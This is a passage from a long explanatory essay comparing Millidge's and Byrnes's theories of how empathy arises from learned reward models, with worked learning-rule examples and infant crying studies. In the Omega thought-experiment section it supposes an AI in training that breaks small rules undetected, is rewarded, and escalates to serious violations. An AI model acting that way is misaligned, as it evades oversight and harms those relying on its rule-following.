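The child in the example would do the same. She predicts −0.5 when the other girl is in pain, feels nothing, and corrects her prediction. Suppose her own pains alternate with the other girl's, and each correction changes the weight of every feature present by a tenth of the error. Her response to the other girl's pain shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.09 after ten rounds and −0.03 after twenty. This is the extinction problem again, with the child's own pain as the original trigger. As with the newspaper reports, the response ends at zero, because a weight of +1/3 on *her* cancels the −1/3 left on *pain*. The child's own pain still counts as −1.

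The example also weakens Millidge's point about storage. The child still has only one concept of pain, and one extra weight was enough to cancel its effect. If she could attach that weight only to this particular girl, the next stranger in pain would again produce a response of −1/3. But she presumably also has a general idea of *someone else*, and can attach the weight to that idea.

Byrnes accepts that spillover happens at first, so a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that the shared concepts last. Some of the same neurons probably fire when he thinks about being happy himself and when he thinks about Ahmed being happy, and he suspects that evolved social instincts use this overlap. But he says that the overlap's direct effect on motives "doesn't even last five minutes, let alone a lifetime". The five minutes are rhetorical, since the actual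 time would depend on how fast the reward model learns and how often the person sees others suffer without being harmed themselves.

In an exchange under Millidge's essay, Byrnes mentioned that he still cringes when he sees someone take a hard punch in the stomach, which is awkward for his own side. His later explanation resembles the smoke detector principle. Needless cringing does so little harm that the brain should learn only slowly from false alarms. He also rarely sees real punches, and punches on television hardly affect him any more. He thinks the brain is much more careful about motives, and guesses that it devotes something like 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to judging whether to cringe. If so, spillover might explain why people keep wincing at others' pain, but not why they keep wanting to help.

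Millidge replied that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. Byrnes suspected that they mostly learn to direct their attention away from unpleasant sights. Millidge thought simple desensitization more likely, especially for shared pleasure, which people would want to seek out rather than avoid. That is a good argument against Byrnes's explanation, but it doesn't help the theory that spillover is the source of adult concern, because the more readily such feelings fade, the less they can explain why a sixty-year-old gives to charity.

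### Simulation and the off-switch

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had expected a different argument for empathy by default. In that argument, other people are the most important part of a person's surroundings and are very hard to predict, but a person's own brain is excellent at simulating them. Simulating someone's experience activates some of the same bodily circuits as having it, and so leads to similar feelings.

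Byrnes agrees that people simulate each other, but denies that this makes them care. Another participant in the discussion described coming from behind to win a strategy game, picturing the opponent's dismay, and chuckling at it. Simulating that dismay more accurately would not have made the winner feel sorry. Byrnes adds that the brain transfers a feeling from one case to another only when the reason for it also transfers. Someone who enjoys sliding a fork into tofu can expect to enjoy sliding one into feta, but someone who eats tofu for its taste can't assume that feta will taste good too. A sociopath who sees Ahmed get punched might momentarily imagine being punched himself, remember that it isn't happening to him, and carry on untroubled. Byrnes doubts that such a brief feeling could explain why people submit to torture for the sake of others.

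Value can also spill over in the wrong form. As one of Millidge's readers observed, simulating someone who likes chocolate might make a person want to eat chocolate rather than want the other person to have it, which is likely to cause conflict when chocolate is scarce. People also don't have to simulate everyone. They have good reason to predict what a boss or a kidnapper will do, but a famine victim has no power over a newspaper reader, who can ignore the story without losing anything.

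*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, an essay with a similar theory, reverses the order, so that people modeled others before they modeled themselves. Early humans had to predict the other members of their band, who affected how much food they got, and they later reused the circuits that evolved for this to model themselves. According to the essay, when someone predicts that Thag, a fellow band member, will be happy, the brain stores the prediction at the "same memory address" as predictions about its owner's own happiness. A second circuit reads that address and follows a rule: if you predict that you will be happy, be happy. Predicting Thag's happiness therefore makes the predictor happy too, unless a flag marks the prediction as being about someone else. The essay adds an evolutionary reason for this arrangement to persist, which is that being nice to people by default resembles tit-for-tat,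 the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

The essay cites reviews of brain research that describe shared emotion as automatic unless inhibited. But an adult's automatic response could come from an innate circuit, spillover or long practice. The author admits to speculating about how people came to model themselves. The author also can't explain why people should share feelings by default when they don't seem to understand them by default, even though understanding supposedly comes first.

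The flag is a bigger problem. A person constantly needs something like it to track whose toothache is whose, and a brain that can set it for an enemy could learn to set it for everybody. If evolution prevents this because cooperation is beneficial, then lasting empathy depends on an evolved mechanism after all. Tit-for-tat also works between partners who will meet again, so it gives no reason to keep empathy switched on for a stranger abroad. The line of fiction that prompted the essay even labels the switch "enemy", "foreigner" or sometimes just "stranger".

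### Whether childhood makes concern pay

Another reply to Byrnes is that the reward model does correct its mistakes, but valuing other people's welfare isn't one of them. Small children depend on others for almost everything. A child who makes his mother smile may be more likely to get fed, so her happiness predicts his own.

Byrnes answers that people change their learned behaviour when circumstances change. As a child he learned not to drive, because it was illegal and dangerous, but he began driving without hesitation when he was old enough. By the same logic, he should have stopped caring whether his parents were happy once he could support himself. He adds that adolescents are notorious for ignoring their parents' welfare while they still depend on it. His critic replied that being nice to people remains beneficial in almost every environment, so adults have nothing to unlearn. This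 may well be true of being nice to neighbours and colleagues, but Byrnes points out that people who are kind only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, and an anonymous gift to a famine victim doesn't benefit the giver in that way.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, suggested that people turn lessons about what benefits them into moral principles and keep them when their situation suddenly changes. Byrnes objected that people also learn to wear shoes that fit and to use a bookmark, yet nobody thinks it immoral not to. He attributes the special force of moral rules to people's innate drive to follow norms, especially norms that would impress people they admire. Barnett agreed that only some lessons become principles, and guessed that these are the ones adults teach in moral terms. His guess is close to the view that concern for unseen victims comes from norms. Barnett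 also thinks this concern is usually weak, since few people would pay much to prevent a distant genocide.

A simulation shows that the effects of childhood could last if the child internalized its caregiver's rewards. In *Value Internalization* (2024), Rong and Kleiman-Weiner placed two agents on a five-by-five grid, with a boulder between one of them and a green square. Only the other agent, the learner, could move the boulder, and a simulated caregiver rewarded it when its companion reached the square. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left, and an ordinary learner soon stopped helping. A second version had used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal model of them. When the caregiver left, this model supplied the rewards, and the learner kept helping, even in new layouts.

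The second learner kept its concern because its internal model learned only from rewards that the caregiver gave. If the model had kept learning in the caregiver's absence, with each missing reward counted as a zero, it would presumably have learned to predict no reward. The model also needed enough data. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the usual amount, in a simpler task without a companion, the agent went in loops, collecting internal reward without reaching the goal. These results don't test Millidge's theory directly, because the learner helped for the caregiver's rewards and not because its companion's situation resembled its own. But they do support Byrnes's claim that an ordinary learner drops a concern that no longer brings reward.

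### What would separate the two positions

Humans are poor subjects for deciding between Millidge and Byrnes, because nobody can remove whatever social instincts evolution has given them. An artificial learner would be better, because an experimenter could reward it only for its own states, place it among others whose fortunes neither affect nor predict its own, and track the value it assigns to their pain. Millidge would be right if this value stayed well below zero after thousands of episodes, although the learner could easily tell itself from the others, and Byrnes would be right if it shrank towards zero. Some researchers have trained AI systems to represent themselves and others in similar ways, but this wouldn't settle the matter, because the training itself would maintain the overlap.

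Millidge seems to expect the second result. In the comments on his essay, he agreed with a critic that the effect will probably disappear if the system optimizes strongly against it. Byrnes had also asked him why people who see others eat chocolate, but get none themselves, don't stop enjoying the sight. Millidge answered that they often do. He proposed that when they don't, the brain may pass the signal to another region, which detects whether it concerns a friend or an enemy and then delivers a real reward or punishment. A friend's pain would then be punishing in itself, so the reward model's prediction of punishment would be correct. Byrnes could accept this, since he argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that desires last only as long as they keep predicting reward, but he objects that Millidge doesn't say how the region would tell a friend from an enemy.

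Once Millidge allows such a mechanism, little of the dispute about human beings remains. The region has to recognise that a thought concerns someone else, and genes can't wire it directly to that idea, just as they can't wire it to the idea of suffering. It therefore needs some innate starting point, which is close to the special detector that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. Millidge can still say that the brain doesn't need a detector for suffering as such, because it has already learned what suffering is from the person's own feelings. Byrnes largely agrees. His circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* takes predictors trained on a person's own feelings and applies them to other people, with the learning switched off.

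Millidge and Byrnes differ more about machines. In his essay, Millidge hoped that an AGI with a learned reward model would naturally develop some care for humans. In the discussion, he described spillover more modestly, as a starting point that designers could extend. Byrnes thinks it would vanish almost at once unless the designers built something to preserve it.

Whatever preserves people's concern for others must also work for victims they will never meet. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes imagines a supernatural being who offers to buy his spouse a small bubble tea if he vaporizes a planet of happy aliens, too far away for him ever to see or hear. He would refuse. Shared concepts may explain why he thinks of the aliens as able to suffer, but they don't explain why a lifetime without contact with aliens hasn't taught him that their suffering does him no harm.

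## Byrnes's model of an innate detector that trains a learned predictor

Byrnes proposes that the brain learns how to respond to other people's feelings mainly while people are nearby. When nobody is there, it keeps responding but stops learning, so someone who never meets an alien can't learn from that absence that aliens' suffering does them no harm. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes a circuit that could work this way. Byrnes builds most of it from parts that he thinks the brain also uses for simpler reactions, such as fear of spiders.

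### Two subsystems and the gap between them

Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns its contents, including the world model, during a lifetime. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that produce innate reactions and rewards.

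In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that seems to respond to undernourishment. These neurons produce hunger, make food rewarding, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. He expects similar small circuits to produce social reactions. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls his division of the brain part of a "remarkable synthesis" of the field. Its author was already sympathetic to this kind of view, having proposed since 2016 that evolution built many specialised signals for training different parts of the cortex.

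The division makes social feelings hard to explain. Suppose that Rita, an acquaintance of Byrnes, makes a remark about politics which implies that he is stupid. It stings at once, but only because he understands her grammar, her politics and what she left unsaid. The Learning Subsystem holds all of that in a code that the genome couldn't specify in advance, but the Steering Subsystem has to produce the sting. The brain can't simply learn the connection, because learning needs some signal to mark which remarks were insults. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. A famine report raises the same problem, because the reader understands it through the Learning Subsystem, while the feeling has to come from the Steering Subsystem.

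### Detecting that somebody is there

Byrnes begins with innate detectors for *conspecifics*, members of one's own species. In humans, they respond to faces, ways of walking, voices and certain kinds of touch. He suspects the visual detectors are in or near the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that receives signals from the eyes, and that the inferior colliculus plays the same role for sound. He is confident that such detectors exist because almost all animals treat their own species differently from everything else when they mate, fight and look after others. If he is right that blind people have normal social intuitions, no single sense can be indispensable.

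In Byrnes's circuit, these detectors indicate only that a person is present, so a laughing face triggers them as well as a weeping one. In Blair's model, by contrast, a sad face or a cry is itself the trigger. Byrnes doesn't rule out inborn reactions to particular sounds, but in his circuit the information about how the person feels comes from a source other than these detectors.

All the detectors feed into a single signal in the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes originally called this signal the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. In 2026 he renamed it the social attention reflex, because he had come to think of it as a brief, involuntary reaction, like a startle, that shifts a person's attention. He guesses it is somewhere in the hypothalamus.

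### How a thought can raise the flag

In Byrnes's model, the flag can be raised without a real face or voice because the circuit includes a *learned predictor*, which maps the contents of thought to an innate reaction and is trained on occasions when that reaction occurs. For example, when a spider runs across the floor, the brainstem produces a jolt of arousal. The predictor receives whatever the cortex is representing at that moment, compares its output with the jolt, and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. After a few such encounters, it fires at the word "spider", at cobwebs and perhaps at one corner of the basement.

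The predictor's output also goes back to the Steering Subsystem, which can react to it as if the original trigger had occurred. Byrnes calls this *defer-to-predictor mode* and describes it as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. This is how merely hearing about a spider can make someone nervous.

Small children's fear of strangers may work similarly, although Byrnes offers this example as practice in thinking about such circuits, not as an established finding. An innate detector registers an unfamiliar adult, and the default reaction is fear. If the stranger stays, is friendly and brings out a new toy, the child eventually relaxes, and the predictor learns this reaction. On the next visit, the predictor signals safety, the Steering Subsystem defers to it, and the child is happy to play.

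The flag has its own learned predictor, which learns from occasions when people are present. Afterwards, the thought of an absent sister can raise the flag, but the predictor can also raise it by mistake. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes mentions people who worry about the welfare of teddy bears, and he puts the Google engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of the chatbot LaMDA in the same category.

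### Reading out another person's feelings

Byrnes uses *interoception*, the sense of what is happening in one's own body, to get from "someone is there" to "someone is suffering". The cortex forms concepts of feelings such as pleasure, stress and pain from this sense. Another learned predictor links those concepts with the person's actual bodily state, and it learns only while the person is paying attention to their own body. It learns, for instance, that the feeling of stress goes with being stressed. This turns an unlabelled pattern in the cortex into a signal on a fixed line to the Steering Subsystem, which is what solving the symbol grounding problem requires.

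When the flag goes up, it briefly draws attention away from the person's own body. The person's concepts of feelings no longer have to match what the body is doing, so they come to fit the rest of the person's thoughts, which are then about somebody else. Suppose a woman has often noticed herself smiling when she was pleased, so her concepts of smiling and pleasure are linked. She sees her colleague Zoe smile. The smile activates her concept of pleasure, which makes the predictor fire. Because the flag is up, the woman's Steering Subsystem treats the signal as Zoe's pleasure rather than the woman's own.

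Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It lasts a fraction of a second, and he admits that "simulation" may be too grand a word for an association between a sight and the idea of a feeling. It doesn't require taking Zoe's perspective. The circuit handles only feelings. A colleague can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but the Steering Subsystem has no innate reaction to saxophones.

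The circuit distinguishes between the two people's feelings. In Byrnes's example, Zoe is a tyrannical boss whose visits are stressful for her employee. A predictor that receives sights learns this and makes the employee tense whenever Zoe comes down the corridor. The predictor that receives concepts of feelings responds instead to how Zoe seems to feel. The employee can therefore be tense while their brain still registers that Zoe is cheerful. Byrnes answers the objection that people know whose toothache is whose by explaining that the circuit depends on that distinction.

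Emotional contagion is a separate outcome, in which the observer comes to feel what the other person feels. Byrnes suggests that this happens if the signal is strong and lasts long enough for the Steering Subsystem to start deferring to it. He thinks contagion always favours kindness, because the observer then wants the shared bad feeling to stop. But he also says the observer may shut the sufferer out, so "always" seems too strong.

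### Friends, enemies and high stakes

Knowing that someone is in pain can please a sadist, so the circuit needs something to turn the information into a motive. Byrnes adds two quantities. One is positive for people whom the observer regards as friends and negative for enemies. The other is the brief jump in physiological arousal that occurs when the observer notices the person, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams, but a simple formula has the same structure:

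reward = *f* × *a* × *p*

Here *f* is the friend-or-enemy value, *a* is arousal, and *p* is how the other person seems to feel, from −1 for misery to +1 for delight. If a boss and a neighbour are both friends (*f* = 1) and both look miserable (*p* = −1), but the boss produces an arousal of 0.8 and the neighbour 0.2, then the boss's misery has a value of −0.8 and the neighbour's has a value of −0.2. For an enemy, *f* is negative, so the enemy's misery has a positive value and the observer enjoys it. Byrnes therefore calls this the compassion/spite circuit.

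Byrnes thinks that the brain comes to treat people as friends partly because they are around when good things happen, as when someone provides food. It can also switch between treating someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two. He suggests that when a speaker deplores Genghis Khan's massacres but admires his leadership in the same sentence, the speaker's brain switches from enemy to friend halfway through. The same might happen to a soldier who pities a wounded opponent and goes on fighting the opponent's army.

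The formula suggests that people will feel little concern for unseen victims. A stranger in a distant famine has never helped or harmed a newspaper reader and can't affect her life, so *f* and *a* may both be close to zero. The reader might still respond if the report makes her think of the victim as a child like her own, since that could raise both.

Byrnes also derives a desire for approval from the same circuit. The flag goes up most reliably when another person makes eye contact, or walks over and says "hey". The other person is usually thinking about the observer then, so the feelings that the circuit registers are often *about* the observer. People therefore learn to want others to be pleased with them in particular, and Byrnes thinks that much norm-following and status-seeking comes from this. If so, the circuit that makes the woman wince for her brother also gives her a motive to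 donate to famine relief when her church expects it, even if the famine victims hardly move her.

### The spider that has left the field of view

*Social drives 1* uses a spider to explain why it matters where generalization takes place. A person sees a big spider, then closes their eyes. The spider is as dangerous as before, but the genes can build a detector only for a spider in view, because no particular sensory input corresponds to the situation "there is probably a spider near me that I can't see".

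Suppose generalization occurs only after the brain issues a reward. When the detector fires, the brain issues a negative reward, and the learner that sets a person's wants and aversions then makes similar thoughts unpleasant too. The thought of the hidden spider is unpleasant at first, but no negative reward follows it, so the aversion to that thought fades. The person learns that they can end the unpleasantness by closing their eyes.

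If generalization also occurs *upstream*, the learned predictor comes before the reward. The thought of the hidden spider makes the predictor fire, the Steering Subsystem reacts, and the brain issues a real negative reward. Because the thought keeps triggering negative reward, the learner has nothing to correct. Byrnes says that a person can similarly get a jolt of pleasure on realising that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

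Byrnes argued in *Against empathy-by-default* that Millidge's spillover would quickly vanish because it is downstream of reward. Generalization upstream of reward also changes the calculation for the famine donor. No cry followed her reading, so *λ* in the Rescorla–Wagner rule was 0 and her response decayed. But if the thought of a starving child itself causes a negative reward, *λ* isn't 0, and the learner that shapes her wants isn't trained on the missing cry.

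That moves the extinction problem to the learned predictor, which could in principle learn that famine reports never come with the innate reaction it was trained on. Something has to protect the predictor's response from extinction.

Deferring to the predictor partly protects a learned reaction from being unlearned. If the predictor's output produces the reaction, and the reaction then serves as the predictor's training signal, the two always match. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, *λ* equals *V*, so the error is zero and the prediction stays the same. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), also by Byrnes, connects this with what the writer Scott Alexander calls trapped priors. Someone with a phobia may encounter thousands of harmless garden spiders and remain afraid, because each encounter is frightening and so seems to confirm the fear. But carefully designed exposure therapy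 can work on phobias, and children do get used to strangers. The brain therefore sometimes stops deferring, so a lasting concern for unseen victims would need something more dependable.

### Learning only in company

Byrnes's simplest example of *gated learning* is the gosling, which learns to follow whatever motherlike object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. This is usually its mother but can be a boot or a box. He suggests that a crude innate detector trains a "mother" predictor during those hours, after which the error signal stays at zero and the predictor keeps what it has learned.

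For people, the gate would have to open and close throughout life. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes proposes that the predictor behind the flag learns only when the innate detectors sense a person. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts that resemble what it learned. As a result, people learn compassion around others and don't unlearn it when they are alone.

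Byrnes's test case is the story about the bubble tea and the vaporized planet, which he calls "Omega hates aliens". On the first day, the supernatural being Omega offers to protect 100,000 people from HIV permanently if Byrnes presses a button that puts a speck of dust in one alien's eye, and he presses it. The offers get worse each day until, on the tenth, he refuses to vaporize a planet for his spouse's bubble tea.

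Byrnes compares himself with an AI in training that breaks a small rule, doesn't get caught, and gets what it wanted. Ordinary learning makes it more willing to break rules, and it moves on to serious ones. Pressing the first button is rewarding too, so it might start Byrnes on the same path. He says it doesn't, because he knows the aliens are suffering, and thinking about that is as unpleasant as stubbing a toe. The AI's reward depends only on what others can observe, so an undetected harm doesn't reduce it.

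The aliens have no faces and talk by gurgling, so they wouldn't set off an innate detector even if they were in the room. On Byrnes's account, his learned predictors respond to them because his concept of a suffering alien overlaps with concepts he acquired around people. But the story is only a thought experiment, and his certainty that he would refuse doesn't show which mechanism would make him refuse.

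Byrnes's two essays put the gate in different places. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, it controls the predictor that recognises people, and opens when a person is present. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, it controls the predictor that identifies feelings, and opens when someone attends to their own body. The two accounts are compatible, and Byrnes says that the one in *Perils*, the newer essay, is simplified. But the simplification hides a problem. A predictor that learned only when people were present would have no examples of situations without people, so it could fit all its training by firing constantly, even at trees and tables.

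The predictor therefore needs some training on scenes with nobody in them. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests a gate that allows training when someone attends to what is in front of them and blocks it when they daydream or remember. If a woman looked closely at a tree, the predictor would learn that trees aren't people, but imagining her sister would not train it. Reading a report about a victim is less clear, because she alternates quickly between looking at the page and imagining the victim. If the gate is open while she imagines the victim, the report trains the predictor too.

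### An example with two inputs

Byrnes gives no numbers for gated learning. The following example is an illustration of the principle and not part of his model, which doesn't use a cry as its training signal. A girl's predictor has two inputs. The percept *s* is 1 when she hears a cry and 0 when she doesn't. The concept *c* is 1 when she thinks that someone is suffering and 0 when she doesn't. Her response is

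*w*<sub>s</sub>*s* + *w*<sub>c</sub>*c*

where the two weights start at zero. The correct answer, or label, is 1 when her innate cry detector fires and 0 when it doesn't. After each occasion, the weight of every active input changes by a tenth of the error.

At first she learns only from her brother, who cries when he is hurt, so both inputs and the label are 1. The weights receive identical corrections and stop changing at 0.5 each, because together they then give the right answer. If she later reads about a famine, *s* is 0 because she can't hear the victims, but *c* is 1. Her inborn reaction to a sound now extends to them at a strength of 0.5.

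If the reports also train the predictor, each one has a label of 0 because no cry detector fires. When reports and real cries alternate, her response to a report falls to 0.17 after twenty rounds and below 0.01 after a hundred. The weights approach 1 for the cry and 0 for the concept. Those weights predict the detector's output perfectly, but they leave her concern dependent on hearing a cry. Gating prevents this by excluding the reports from training, so the weights stay at 0.5.

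But her brother also pretends to be hurt. When he howls and she knows he is faking, *s* is 1 and *c* is 0, but the label is still 1 because the detector can't distinguish a feigned cry from a real one. He is in the room, so the gate is open. Her response of 0.5 is too low, and the correction raises only the weight on the cry. The next time he is really hurt, the two weights add up to more than 1, so both come down a little. If real and feigned cries alternate, her response to a famine report falls to 0.25 after twenty rounds and 0.01 after a hundred. If he pretended less often, the weights would take longer to reach the same values.

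Gating alone isn't enough, but it works if the predictor never receives the percept of the cry and has to rely on the concept. Real cries then raise the weight on the concept to 1, so a report produces a full response. A feigned cry changes nothing because no input is active.

| What trains the predictor | Weight on the cry | Weight on the concept | Final response to a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cries only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
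| Real cries and reports | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real and feigned cries, with reports gated out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real and feigned cries, with reports gated out and no cry input | none | 1 | 1 |

The gate is still needed after the cry input is removed. Without it, equal numbers of real cries and reports would leave the weight on the concept near 0.5, and nineteen reports for every cry would leave it near 0.05. Quiet suffering can also weaken the girl's response. When she sits with a sick grandmother who makes no sound, she has the concept and a person is present, but the label is 0, so the visit weakens her response if the gate is open.

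Byrnes's circuit largely avoids these problems. The predictor that identifies feelings receives concepts of feelings rather than sights and sounds, and it is trained on the person's own state rather than on a cry, so neither a lying brother nor a silent grandmother would mislead it. Byrnes gives it those inputs so that it can separate Zoe's stress from her employee's, but in the example they matter as much as the gate. The cry is also less important than it first appears. In Byrnes's model, innate detectors pick out people, and a person learns what pain is like from their own pain, so a cry is mostly evidence that somebody else is in pain.

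### Stray associations and long isolation

A reader of Byrnes's essay doubted that the learning could be selective enough. The reader argued that when a spider appears in a dark corner, the predictor should link the reaction with everything the person has in mind, including the corner, a friend standing nearby and the clothes they are wearing. Byrnes answered that attention shifts about ten times a second, and that the spider captures it when the predictor learns. The reader replied that anyone looking at a spider that had landed on an old exercise bike would also see the bike, but the reader didn't expect to become afraid of exercise bikes.

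Byrnes conceded the point about attention and accepted the conclusion. He thinks a little fear does attach to the bike, but the predictor spreads it over that particular bike, bikes in general, the basement and the lighting. In a bright gym, the fear that remains is too weak to notice. It would become noticeable if the person went back to the same basement, or if spiders jumped out of five different bikes in a few months. Otherwise, a series of uneventful encounters with bikes would presumably erase it.

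That answer is reasonable for spiders, but it relies on extinction to remove stray associations, and gated learning limits extinction. A gate that preserves compassion for absent people can therefore also preserve prejudice against them. Suppose a boy has one frightening encounter with a man with a certain accent and never meets anyone else who has it. If his predictors learn only when other people are present, nothing he reads about people with that accent will directly correct his reaction.

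Another reader asked about someone who sees no human face for months, in person, in pictures or on a phone. Without fresh training, the concept "she feels pain" might drift away from the pattern the predictor recognises, and the person would in effect become a psychopath. Byrnes doesn't think his theory firmly predicts this, because the outcome depends on how quickly concepts change. Adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, which suggests that the brain's code stays fairly stable after early childhood. He had a vague impression that isolation harms people but hadn't looked into the research.

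Memory is fair evidence that concepts don't dissolve in a few months. But Byrnes worries about a similar drift in machines. He argues that if engineers attached a fixed desire to an AGI's concept of human flourishing, the desire would have an unstable basis, because a concept is a bundle of associations that shifts as the machine learns. He thinks people cope with unfamiliar cases by thinking them over and consulting their inborn reactions again. The brain therefore has to limit the training of its predictors without stopping it. Too much training narrows a person's concern to whatever actually triggers the detectors, and too little may leave it attached to outdated ideas.

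### Whether people are really like this

Some readers thought the Omega story makes people look better than they are. One expected at least 1% to 5% of people to keep pressing the button, and attributed much good behaviour to the need for trading partners and the fear of getting caught. Another pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer every day, and rarely objected. This reader thought concern for distant beings comes more from culture and deliberate reasoning, and gave utilitarianism as an example of a moral outlook that hardly anyone held before the eighteenth century.

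Byrnes replied that he was explaining how such compassion can exist at all, not saying that it is common. He said indifference needs no explanation, since he is indifferent to countless things, such as whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves. He also denied that utilitarian concern is foreign to human nature. Moral movements draw on feelings such as compassion, spite and indignation, and nobody campaigns for trees with even numbers of leaves. He thinks people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because inborn drives make them want to.

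The example of the leaves shows that a moral movement needs some motive that people already have, but not that the motive is compassion for the victims. A man might give to famine relief because people he admires do so, and Byrnes's circuit would explain that equally well through the desire for approval. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says that a principle such as preventing suffering wherever it occurs appeals to people because thinking about it feels good, and that compassion and the desire for approval are probably the main reasons it does. He accepts most of Bloom's practical advice, but thinks that the rational compassion Bloom recommends comes largely from the empathy Bloom rejects.

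### How sympathy misses its target

The slave owners are less of a problem for Byrnes than they might seem, because his circuit can fail in several ways. *Social drives 1* lists five:

- The observer isn't thinking about the sufferer.
- The observer is thinking about them but doesn't instinctively see a person, perhaps because a deformity holds the observer's attention or because the sufferer seems like an automaton.
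- The observer sees them as an enemy, so that their suffering is welcome.
- The observer sees them as unimportant, which lowers arousal and weakens the response.
- The observer believes that they are doing well when they aren't.

A slave owner could do all of these in a single day. The list is also so long that almost any case of callousness fits somewhere in it, which makes the theory harder to refute.

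People have a motive to cause these failures, because sympathy is painful. The easiest method is to look away and think about something else. Byrnes connects this with compassion fatigue, in which those who work with traumatized people burn out and leave. People can also persuade themselves that the victim is an enemy, unimportant or really fine.

A reader asked why the brain doesn't unlearn the knowledge that leads to painful thoughts about others. Byrnes answered that the world model learns by predicting what will happen, not by choosing pleasant beliefs. Someone at a desk in Boston can't really believe they are scuba diving off Madagascar, and someone who knows that Sally is unhappy can't just decide that she is happy. They can avoid the subject, or slowly persuade themselves that she is happy.

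Byrnes therefore has to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion, that anxiety draws their attention back against their will, and that love or a general interest in other people may hold it there. These reasons are weaker for a victim abroad, partly because nobody notices if a reader skips an article, as a friend would if someone stopped calling. Byrnes regards the response to news of a distant earthquake as "several steps removed" from the innate signals that anchor it, unlike stage fright, where the speaker can look the audience in the eye. His model thus allows for concern about unseen victims but gives no reason to expect much of it.

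### Which parts are guesswork

Byrnes says his confidence declines from the beginning of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* to the end. He regards the innate detectors, the learned predictors and the two subsystems as solid, although Carruthers and others dispute his claim that the cortex starts out blank. He feels "pretty good" about his newer ideas on attention, gating and the reading-out of feelings. The compassion/spite circuit is speculative and, in his words, "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the friend-or-enemy neurons are, or how the brain would switch the learning off. In May 2026 he rewrote the parts on attention, learning and the reading-out of feelings to correct errors, so the details may change again.

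Byrnes would test the model by tracing neurons. Researchers could find an innate face detector, follow its outputs, and examine each target as a candidate for the flag. He expects much less from psychological experiments. When a reader proposed measuring whether stage fright increases with the number of faces a speaker looks at, Byrnes said he could explain either result, because looking at the audience might cause the fright, or frightened speakers might avoid looking.

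This is candid, but if the model fits either result, neither result is much evidence for it. Gated learning is easier to test, because it implies that reading many reports of suffering without meeting the victims shouldn't by itself weaken a person's response to the next report. If the response did weaken, experimenters would have to rule out that the readers had merely learned to look away.

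## Experiments with infants and young children

Infants have had much less time to learn than adults, so they are the best human subjects for finding out which responses to distress come first. Experiments with toddlers can then show how early children show concern when the distress cue is missing. Researchers can't use infants to test whether reports of suffering weaken a person's response to later reports, because infants can't read them.

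### Newborns who cry at crying

In 1971 the psychologist Marvin Simner reported that three-day-old babies cried more when they heard a recording of another newborn crying than when they heard white noise, a synthetic cry or the cry of an older infant. Hoffman and Abraham Sagi later got a similar result, and Martin and Clark found in 1982 that the cry of an infant chimpanzee was also less effective at making newborns cry.

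Babies' reaction to cries is slow for an alarm response. Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contagious Crying Revisited* that early experimenters played cries for four to six minutes, and that the babies became upset only after two or three.

Dondi, Simion and Caltran (1999) tested whether newborns can tell another baby's cry from their own. They played one or the other to 20 awake newborns. Those who heard another baby showed facial distress more often and for longer, and their sucking slowed. Twenty sleeping newborns reacted similarly, but later and less strongly.

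Heyes (2018), in *Empathy is not in our genes*, argues that even this early response may be learned. A hungry baby feels distress while hearing its own crying. By the third day this has happened often, so the sound of crying may cause distress. Other newborns sound most like the baby itself, which would explain why their cries have the greatest effect. Heyes adds that if babies were born sensitive to other people's suffering, they should respond to older infants too. This is a weak argument against a crude inborn detector, which could respond to the low pitch of a newborn's cry and miss the higher cries of older babies, although it isn't obvious how such a narrow detector would be useful.

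If babies learn the response from their own crying, recordings of their own cries should upset them most. Heyes finds some sign of this in Simner's work, but Dondi and colleagues found the opposite, and so did Martin and Clark. Heyes replies that the other babies' cries were newer to the listeners. In Martin and Clark's study, the babies had made their own recorded cries only 30 seconds before the test. The reply is reasonable, but a theory is hard to test with recordings if it can explain one result by learning and the opposite result by novelty.

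PsyPost's *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech, study finds* describes a response that familiarity alone doesn't explain, since fetuses hear speech for months and hear no crying until birth. But crying is also the only communicative sound that newborns can make themselves, so the result is consistent with both Heyes's view and her opponents'. A decisive test would need babies who had never heard themselves cry, and most babies cry as soon as they are born. If Heyes is right, the response to other babies starts from the baby's own distress, much as in Millidge's theory, and contagious crying isn't evidence for an innate detector.

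The case for inborn mimicry, another of Hoffman's early modes, is weaker still. Jensen and colleagues accept that newborns copy facial expressions, but Heyes cites a more recent study that tested over 100 infants on 11 gestures, at four ages between one and nine weeks, and found no evidence that newborns imitate. Babies can't see their own faces, so she thinks they learn which expression goes with which feeling from adults who copy them. When mothers and babies are face to face, one matches the other about once a minute, and in 79% of cases the mother copies the baby.

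### A cry and other unpleasant noises

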